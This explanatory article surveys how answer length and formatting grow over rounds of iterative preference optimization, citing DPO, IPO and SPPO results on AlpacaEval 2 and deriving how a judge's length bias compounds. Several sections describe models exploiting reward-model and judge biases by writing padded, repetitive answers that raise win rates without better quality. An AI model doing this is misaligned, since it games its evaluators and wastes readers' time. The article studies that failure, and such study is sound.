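# Growth in Length and Formatting Across Rounds of Iterative Preference Optimization

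## What happens in a round of iterative preference optimization?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and trains the model to write answers like the better one more often. Iterative preference optimization repeats this process in rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a judge ranks them, and the model trains on the ranking. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and many papers call a round an iteration.

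The judge is imperfect, and its biases can accumulate across rounds. If its rankings slightly favor long answers, or answers with headings and bullet points, a round of training moves the policy a little in that direction, and the next round starts from the shifted policy.

### One prompt, one round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with settings close to the common pattern. They had the policy write four answers to each prompt. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ. For the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", one answer might be a single plain sentence and another a bulleted list under a bold heading.

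A judge then scores each answer from 0 to 5. Because the scores vary from run to run, Yuan and colleagues averaged three runs of the judge for each answer. If the four averages are 3.3, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.7, the answer with 4.7 becomes the chosen answer and the answer with 3.3 becomes the rejected one. These two form a preference pair, and the other two answers are not used. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.

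The same steps run over thousands of prompts, and they produced 3,964 pairs in the first such round of this experiment and 6,942 in the second. The policy trains on the pairs, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

A preference pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred. If the answer that scored 4.7 was both more accurate and twice as long, training makes both properties more likely.

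### Who does the judging

The judge can be a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model is a language model trained on human comparisons to give any answer a single numerical score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*). An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. Yuan and colleagues prompt theirs to award up to five points in total, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

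For training in rounds, it matters more whether the judge changes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a fixed external reward model, Athene-RM-8B, so any biases in the judge stayed the same throughout. In the self-rewarding scheme of Yuan and colleagues, the policy judges its own answers, so the judge's biases can shift as the policy changes. The hope is that the judge also improves, and it did somewhat, with its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds. This overall figure would not reveal a growing bias toward longer answers.

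Self-judging is not the default. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used PairRM, an existing reward model, after finding that LLM judges were less accurate and more expensive to run.

### The DPO loss

Most of the experiments on iterative training use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

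$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, would write answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.
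- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen model from which the loss measures the policy's change.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities. It is zero where the policy and the reference model agree and positive where the policy has become more likely to write the answer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
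- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

The reference model appears because Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. To keep the policy close to the reference while it earns a high reward $r(x,y)$, that objective subtracts $\beta$ times a measure of the distance between the two models. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared under the Bradley–Terry model, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$, which can be computed without a separate reward model.

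The table shows what the loss does for one pair of answers with $\beta = 0.1$. The second and third columns give the policy's probability for each answer as a multiple of the reference model's.

| Stage | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Value inside σ | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | × 1 | × 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Chosen doubles, rejected halves | × 2 | × 1/2 | 0.139 | 0.535 | 0.626 |
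| Both fall, rejected falls further | × 1/2 | × 1/8 | 0.139 | 0.535 | 0.626 |
| Large shift | × 22,000 | × 1/22,000 | 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

The second and third rows have the same loss because DPO rewards a rise in the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, which can happen even when both become less likely. For a 200-token answer, the factor of 22,000 in the last row requires a rise of only about 5% in the probability of each token.

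With a larger $\beta$, a smaller movement is enough to reach a given loss. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the second row would already have a loss of 0.405. The loss also gives a pair more weight when the policy has the order wrong and less once the chosen answer is well ahead, as Rafailov and colleagues show from its gradient. In the table, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 in the last row, so training on a pair slows down as the policy learns to prefer the chosen answer.

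In one-off DPO, the reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began, but iterative DPO usually updates it between rounds. *Humanline* (2025) describes an implementation that saves the policy at the end of each round and loads it as both the starting policy and the reference model for the next. Shen and colleagues also update both in every round. Because the policy and reference model are then identical at the start of each round, the ratios return to 1 and every new pair begins at full weight. In the loss, $\beta$ now ties the policy only to the previous round's model, and no term measures the total distance from the original model. Some designs keep the reference fixed instead, and Lanchantin and colleagues used both arrangements.

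### From a fixed dataset to rounds

DPO began as a one-off procedure. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling pairs of answers from the reference model, collecting human preferences and training once on the result. They note that in practice developers would rather reuse public preference datasets than gather new ones. Because the answers in such a dataset never change, as training goes on the policy may be learning from comparisons between texts it is no longer likely to write.

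The name "Iterative DPO" comes from Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. The paper is mainly about a different loss, the Pairwise Cringe Loss, which makes the preferred answer more likely and pushes the probability of each token in the other answer below that of a plausible alternative. The loss no longer applies once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the other. To use this loss in a loop, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human preference pairs, had it write four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, scored these with a fixed reward model, kept the best and worst answers to each prompt, and trained on the old and new pairs together. They then ran the same loop with DPO.

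The second iteration raised DPO's win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 50.2% to 53.6%, and that of the Pairwise Cringe Loss from 52.0% to 54.7%. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. Changes in style had little chance to accumulate in this experiment. The first of its two iterations used human pairs, so the model trained on its own answers only once. Both iterations started from the same fine-tuned model, and test answers were limited to 300 tokens. Later work removed these limits, often without mentioning them.

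Rounds can also be much shorter than a full pass over the data. Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the answers, from never (offline DPO) to every training step (online DPO), with semi-online settings in between. Their results help explain why training on fresh answers has become so common.

### AlpacaEval 2

Much of the evidence on length comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compares the answer with one of its own. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the order of the two answers is random because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the model's answer across all prompts.

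The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It reports the average length of the model's answers in characters as well. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of 2,049 characters, or roughly 350 words, for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline and 1,388 characters for Claude 3 Opus.

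On this benchmark, Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on fresh data worked much better than training on fixed data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with a length-controlled win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO raised it to 53.2%, semi-online DPO with a refresh every ten steps to 81.6%, and online DPO to 83.1%. Answers also tended to grow longer in the semi-online and online runs, which they attributed to the policy exploiting the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Measured quality and length usually rise together in experiments on iterative training, as they did here.

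### Style drift

Style drift is a change in length, formatting or tone that accumulates over rounds without a matching gain in quality. The relevant traits are length, headings, bullet points, bold type, emoji, hedging (phrases such as "may" or "it is worth considering" that soften a claim), and stock openings and closings. Most are easy to count. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes length, headers, lists, bold and similar emphasis, and opening and closing templates among its 25 measures of how texts resemble each other. Readers notice these traits. When annotators rated how alike two answers were in form, their ratings followed the use of lists most closely, then the density of lists and the length of the answers.

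The condition about quality matters, since an answer may be longer because it is better, and people often like structure. In a sample of human preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Drift is the part of the change that doesn't help the reader. In an example from the same work, one answer to the exercise question states in ten words that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The inflated version takes 41 words to name the same three benefits, with "cardiovascular system functionality" in place of a healthy heart and a hedge in the middle.

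The reader of the second version spends more time and has to search for the content. Lists can also make an argument less coherent, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, when it needs connected prose but is cut into points. Longer answers also occupy the hardware for longer, because a model generates text token by token. Shen and colleagues give both reading effort and hardware use as reasons not to judge a training method by benchmark scores alone.

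Scores can mislead because a model can raise its plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues changed only the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline model, whose plain win rate is 50% by construction. The rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1, a weaker model on this benchmark, from 15.7% to 24.4%. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues gained about five points per round on the same measure while its answers grew longer, and a model that had learned only to write more could make gains of that size.

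## How much longer do answers get from round to round?

In most published results, average answer length grew by 15% to 65% over two or three rounds. It grew by only 8% in some runs and roughly quadrupled in one. Unless otherwise noted, lengths below are average characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2, and win rates come from the same benchmark.

### A model that judges its own answers

In the best-known example, from Yuan and colleagues, a Llama 2 70B model's answers averaged 1,092 characters after supervised fine-tuning, 1,552 after one round of DPO on pairs it had ranked itself, and 2,552 after a second round. Length grew 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. (The paper counts the fine-tuned model as iteration 1, so the model after two rounds is iteration 3.) The win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%.

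The answers grew even though the scoring instructions reserve the fifth point for an answer "without extraneous information". Yuan and colleagues note that length "may be a factor in relative performance" and say the link between length and estimated quality needs more study. They give no length-controlled win rate, so these figures don't show how much of the ten-point gain comes from length.

Some of the improvement is probably real. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred each later model to the fine-tuned baseline by a larger margin. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 6.78 to 7.25. But people can favor long answers too. On tests with fixed correct answers, the model got slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder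 ARC science questions.

### Fourfold growth in three rounds

The largest increase comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with plain iterative DPO. In the first round they used existing answers from Nectar, a public preference dataset. In later rounds the model generated two answers to each prompt, and a large reward model, Starling-RM-34B, ranked them. Average answer length rose from 1,376 characters before training to about 5,600 after round 3.

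Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a length penalty, whose answers stayed near 2,000 characters. They applied the penalty only from round 2, so that version's first-round average of 2,058 characters is also a fair estimate for the plain version. On that estimate, the round on existing answers increased length by about 50%, and the two rounds on the model's own answers then multiplied it by 2.7, an increase of about 65% per round.

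Liu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 12% after round 3 in the text, but their results table lists it as 45.5%, alongside a raw win rate of 57.6%. The two rates in the table differ by about 12 points, so the text probably gives the difference by mistake.

By the table's figure, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% before training to 29.6% after one-off DPO and 45.5% after three rounds. Scores fell on two other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the three-round model won 18.1% of comparisons, compared with 22.1% for one-off DPO. On MT-Bench it scored 6.41, below the untrained model's 6.59. Liu and colleagues describe the long answers as full of meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning, so a good length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't guarantee that answers have stayed readable.

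### Three losses on the same base model

The two experiments above differ in almost everything, so they can't show what drives the growth. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison, in which only the loss differed between runs. Each run started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used about 60,000 prompts, split into three parts, one for each round. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the small ranking model PairRM picked the best and worst.

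With $a = \beta\,\Delta(y_w)$ for the chosen answer and $b = \beta\,\Delta(y_l)$ for the rejected one, in the notation of the DPO loss, the three losses are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a-b), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

DPO always rewards a wider gap between $a$ and $b$, while Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) penalizes any departure from a gap of 1. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), Wu and colleagues' method, sets a separate target for each answer, so the chosen one has to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. The SPPO formula above assumes that the judge gives the chosen answer a 100% chance of beating the rejected one. In the experiments, the targets depended on PairRM's estimate of how often each answer would beat the others.

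From 1,676 characters before training, the averages over three rounds were:

- DPO: 1,723, then 2,028, then 2,189
- IPO: 1,693, then 2,660, then 2,760
- SPPO: 1,855, then 2,019, then 2,163

Answers from IPO barely changed in length in round 1, then grew 57% in a single round. SPPO's answers grew steadily, by 7% to 11% per round.

DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 23.81% to 24.23%, then fell to 22.30% in round 3 while its answers grew another 8%. Its raw win rate, which favors longer answers, also fell, so the extra length was no longer helping even by that measure. IPO's length-controlled rate fell in both later rounds, to 20.06%. SPPO's rose every round to reach 28.53%, although its answers ended up within 26 characters of DPO's, so two runs can lengthen equally and still differ greatly in quality.

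Length may not have caused DPO's decline in round 3. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) also saw results peak in round 2 and drop in round 3 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They had deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of pairs, and they attribute the drop to errors that accumulate when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model.

Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's growth to a length bias in PairRM. They point out that PairRM ranks the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, whereas GPT-4 ranks SPPO higher. Some of their other results suggest that the bias is weak or depends on the answers being compared. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the untrained model, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, 9% shorter than that model's usual answers. For the SPPO models, its picks were longer than usual, but by less than 50 characters.

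#### How much the settings matter

Wu and colleagues contrast SPPO's moderate growth with average answer lengths of 2,736 characters for DPO and 2,654 for IPO. The IPO figure does not match any value in their results table. The DPO figure comes from a model released by Snorkel AI, but SPPO's answers are hardly any shorter than those from Wu and colleagues' own DPO run.

The Snorkel model's answers grew by 63% over three rounds of iterative DPO, compared with 31% in the DPO run of Wu and colleagues. Both runs started from the same base model and used the same ranker and split of the prompts, so the difference presumably comes from training settings, which Wu and colleagues tuned in each round for the best win rate according to PairRM.

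In SPPO, Wu and colleagues normally estimated an answer's chance of winning by comparing it with all five samples. When they used only the chosen and rejected answers for the estimate, average length was 1,948, 1,999 and 1,961 characters in successive rounds, so it stopped growing after round 1. The standard version's final answers were about 200 characters longer. Its final raw win rate was higher, at 31.02% against 28.22%, but its length-controlled win rate was almost the same, at 28.53% against 28.26%, so the extra length came with almost no gain in measured quality.

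One of their examples shows what the extra text can look like. The prompt supplies a short paragraph about Roman Brady, a soap opera character, and asks who he is. Before SPPO training, the model answers in 67 words, naming the three actors and the years in which they played him. The answers after the three rounds of SPPO have about 95, 80 and 160 words. The last one lists the actors and dates, then repeats them with vague additions such as "new dimensions to the character". The prompt contains no information to support more detail. Wu and colleagues selected this example, so it may not be typical, and the dip in round 2 shows that the length of a single answer doesn't always follow the average.

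### The same models, measured twice

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, modified SPPO to give less weight to pairs whose two answers mean nearly the same thing. They correctly reprint the lengths and win rates from the SPPO paper and add their own. Trained with S-SPPO, Mistral-7B gave answers averaging 2,039, 2,206 and 2,326 characters over three rounds, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer base model, gave answers averaging 2,114, 2,208 and 2,287.

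Compared with the published SPPO figures, S-SPPO's final answers look 8% longer on Mistral and 11% longer on Llama. But Chen and colleagues also generated new answers from the released SPPO models, and these were longer than the original paper reported, at 2,028, 2,172 and 2,294 characters for Mistral. Compared with these new answers, S-SPPO's final answers are only 1% longer on Mistral and 7% longer on Llama.

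The untrained Mistral model, on the other hand, gave shorter answers in the new measurement, 1,622 characters instead of 1,676. SPPO's growth on Mistral is therefore 29% in one paper and 41% in the other, for what should be the same models on the same prompts. A likely cause is different sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness or the maximum length. The evaluation judge can't be the cause, because it scores the answers only after the model has written them.

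Chen and colleagues also overstate one gain. They write that S-SPPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 14.72% to 30.84%, but the untrained model's length-controlled rate was 17.11%, and 14.72% was its raw win rate.

### Whose answers the model trains on

Shen and colleagues tested whether answer length depends on who wrote the answers in the training pairs. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 once on 60,000 pairs of answers written by other models, and another copy once on 60,000 pairs of the model's own answers. PairRM ranked the answers in both sets. The copy trained on other models' answers averaged 1,623 characters per answer, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on the model's own answers averaged 2,198, which is 35% more than the first copy.

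A length bias in the ranker can't explain this alone, since the ranker was the same. With external answers, ranking by PairRM and by GPT-4 also led to similar lengths (1,623 and 1,664 characters). The model trained on its own answers wrote more, but it also had a higher length-controlled win rate (23.7% against 20.8%). Self-generated answers are a defining feature of iterative training, and they seem to be the source of both its main benefit and its length problem.

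It is less clear how much the rounds themselves contribute. With the same base model, ranker and prompt collection, one pass over 60,000 self-generated pairs gave 2,198 characters here, and three rounds of about 20,000 pairs gave 2,189 in the DPO run of Wu and colleagues. The two teams used different settings, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the total amount of training on the model's own answers could matter as much as how often those answers are refreshed. Shen and colleagues found that iterating made the length problem worse, which they connect with the greater number of training steps.

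### Differences between base models

How much answers grow depends heavily on the base model. Under SPPO, with the same prompts and ranker, answers grew by 29% on Mistral-7B but only 9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 1,899 to 2,066 characters. The Llama model improved more, with its length-controlled win rate rising from 22.92% to 38.77%.

Shen and colleagues ran plain iterative DPO on several base models and concluded that stronger ones generally have fewer length problems. Two versions of Mistral-7B had severe ones. With their own loss, which tends to restrain length, they report these final averages:

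| Base model | Final length (characters) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 2,423 |
| Mistral Large | 2,277 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 2,122 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2,081 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,986 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,977 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,768 |

The three Mistral models have the longest answers, and Mistral Large is the strongest model on the list, so model family may matter as well as strength. Final lengths don't show growth, but compared with the starting lengths in the other papers, answers grew by about 45% for Mistral-7B, 8% for Llama-3-70B and 4% for Llama-3-8B. Much of the research on iterative training uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which probably makes the problem look worse than it would be on a typical model.

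Newer models are still affected, though. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a modified DPO loss, reports an iterative DPO run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a raw win rate of 57.04% and a length-controlled rate of 33.80%. That 23-point gap is almost twice the gap for the openchat-3.5 run in which length grew fourfold. The paper lists the average length as about 3,200 tokens, but the unit is probably characters, since AlpacaEval reports characters and 3,200 tokens would be over 12,000 characters per answer.

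*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model built for corporate use. DPO raised the average answer length on Ru-arena-hard, a Russian counterpart of Arena-Hard, from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. This is an increase of 49%, though the paper describes it as nearly a doubling. The developers then switched to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several fresh answers to each prompt, with a reward model's score as the only signal. The problem got worse, and the model began adding its own questions to its answers and answering them.

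### The runs side by side

The table lists runs with AlpacaEval 2 results. Each sequence starts with the model before preference training, followed by the model after each round. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Base model | Judge in training | Length (characters) | Total growth | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding DPO, Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | The policy itself | 1,092 → 1,552 → 2,552 | 134% | 9.9 → 15.4 → 20.4 | – |
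| DPO, Liu and colleagues | openchat-3.5 | Starling-RM-34B | 1,376 → about 2,058 → – → about 5,600 | about 310% | 12.4 → 30.4 → – → 57.6 | 17.7 → 29.6 → – → 45.5 |
| DPO, Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,723 → 2,028 → 2,189 | 31% | 14.7 → 20.4 → 24.5 → 23.4 | 17.1 → 23.8 → 24.2 → 22.3 |
| DPO, Snorkel AI's model | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,676 → – → – → 2,736 | 63% | 14.7 → – → – → 30.2 | 17.1 → – → – → 26.4 |
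| IPO, Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,693 → 2,660 → 2,760 | 65% | 14.7 → 20.8 → 23.4 → 22.5 | 17.1 → 23.8 → 21.1 → 20.1 |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,855 → 2,019 → 2,163 | 29% | 14.7 → 23.5 → 27.6 → 31.0 | 17.1 → 24.8 → 26.9 → 28.5 |
| SPPO with two-answer estimates, Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,948 → 1,999 → 1,961 | 17% | 14.7 → 23.5 → 27.2 → 28.2 | 17.1 → 23.9 → 26.9 → 28.3 |
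| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | PairRM | 1,899 → 1,962 → 2,021 → 2,066 | 9% | 22.6 → 31.7 → 36.0 → 39.9 | 22.9 → 31.7 → 35.2 → 38.8 |
| SPPO, remeasured by Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,622 → 2,028 → 2,172 → 2,294 | 41% | 15.4 → 29.5 → 35.3 → 39.5 | 18.8 → 28.8 → 32.6 → 34.9 |
| S-SPPO, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | PairRM | 1,622 → 2,039 → 2,206 → 2,326 | 43% | 15.4 → 29.2 → 38.0 → 40.3 | 18.8 → 28.3 → 34.9 → 36.1 |
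| SPPO, remeasured by Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | PairRM | 1,975 → 2,010 → 2,070 → 2,128 | 8% | 28.5 → 36.3 → 43.4 → 46.8 | 28.3 → 35.7 → 42.2 → 44.8 |
| S-SPPO, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | PairRM | 1,975 → 2,114 → 2,208 → 2,287 | 16% | 28.5 → 40.4 → 48.5 → 52.2 | 28.3 → 38.2 → 44.8 → 47.5 |

Proportional growth is a better basis for comparison than final length because the base models' answers start at different lengths. The two runs that started with the shortest answers grew most, and the Llama-3-8B runs, which started with the longest, grew least. Earlier preference training may already have lengthened the newer models' answers and left less to gain from writing more. This is a guess, because there are only four base models and they also differ in strength and training data. Answer length has no firm ceiling near 2,000 characters, since the openchat-3.5 run went far beyond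 that.

Answer lengths from different benchmarks are not comparable, and even which of two models gives longer answers can change. On AlpacaEval 2, the Snorkel model's answers are 26% longer in characters than the SPPO Mistral model's. On Arena-Hard, where Shen and colleagues list lengths in tokens, the Snorkel model's answers are slightly shorter, at 564 tokens against 572. Arena-Hard's prompts are harder and call for different kinds of answers. The unit also matters, because a change in style can alter the number of characters per token.

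Win rates also depend on the evaluation judge. Chen and colleagues used a different GPT-4 Turbo judging setup from the original SPPO paper. They measured a length-controlled win rate of 44.8% for the final Llama-3-8B model trained with SPPO, while the original paper reported 38.8%. This six-point difference is larger than the gain from most single rounds in the table.

The pattern of growth varied across runs. Growth accelerated in the self-rewarding experiment, slowed gradually under SPPO, and came almost entirely in round 2 under IPO. None of these series goes beyond three rounds, so they give little basis for predicting growth in a fourth.

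## Why does a small bias toward length grow with each round?

Length grows because each round applies the judge's preferences to a policy that earlier rounds have already moved toward longer responses. The effect accumulates even if the judge's bias stays constant.

### Length bias in reward models and LLM judges

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement-learning method, on three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). When the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A correlation of 1 would mean the score rose in a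 straight line with length.

PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the gain in reward came from length. In that comparison, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

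They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length and peaks at a chosen target. A panel of simulated annotators preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The corresponding rates for ordinary PPO were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length alone did not determine the annotators' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length apparently taught the model to add useful detail, but this worked only with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons, respectively. Iterative DPO usually has no term that ties the policy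 to the original model, so its extra length may also be less useful.

Newer reward models have a weaker bias toward length, and some are biased against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They compared how the models scored wrong and correct solutions to school math problems, with each correct solution written in a concise version (about 170 words) and a padded one (about 480). The older model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when it was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this overcorrection to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

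Both answers in a preference pair come from the same prompt, so iterative training is affected by the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Their five correlations were −0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17, with an average absolute value of 0.10. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, the average absolute value was 0.32, so a pooled figure can greatly overstate the bias that matters in training.

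These values are far below those reported by Singhal and colleagues. Progress in reward models probably explains only part of the difference, because even the older DeBERTa model reached just 0.17 on these prompts. The prompts and the model that writes the answers seem to matter too. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that PairRM's picks were shorter than average for one model and slightly longer than average for others.

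LLM judges vary at least as much. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers, each consisting of an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
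| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Over 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's score means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. So even the judges that don't reward padding prefer the longer answer when the extra text is needed.

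The longer text tends to win even when nobody has padded it on purpose. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made every summary about 10% as long as its article, the average difference shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

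The 74% doesn't measure bias alone, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. But the training loop uses only the judge's choices, not the reasons for them, so it pushes the model toward longer outputs in either case.

### How the push adds up

Suppose that a judge's reward for an answer is its quality $q$ plus a small bonus for every character:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \lambda\,\ell(y)$$

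Here $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. As the derivation of DPO showed, the optimal policy for a given reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

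where $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ rounds and $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". After $T$ rounds with the same judge, the exponents add up:

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,q(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{T\lambda}{\beta}\,\ell(y)\right)$$

The length term is now $T\lambda/\beta$, $T$ times as strong as after one round. If developers instead keep the original model as the reference throughout, every round has the same target, $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$, and the length term stays at $\lambda/\beta$. Further rounds only bring the policy closer to that target.

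The quality term also grows with $T$, so a moving reference strengthens the push toward quality as well as the push toward length. But the push toward quality may fade sooner. Once nearly all answers to a prompt are good, little variation in quality remains for the judge to reward, while answers can keep getting longer.

#### A worked example

If $\lambda/\beta = 0.0005$ per character, an answer that is 1,000 characters longer than another of equal quality gains a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ in relative probability each round. After three rounds, the combined factor is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$.

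The effect on average length depends on the shape of the length distribution. If lengths follow a normal distribution, each round adds $0.0005 \times 500^2 = 125$ characters to the average. Real answer lengths can't be negative, and often a few answers are much longer than the rest. A gamma distribution has this shape. If it starts with the same mean and standard deviation, its mean after $T$ rounds is $1{,}000/(1 - 0.125\,T)$ characters.

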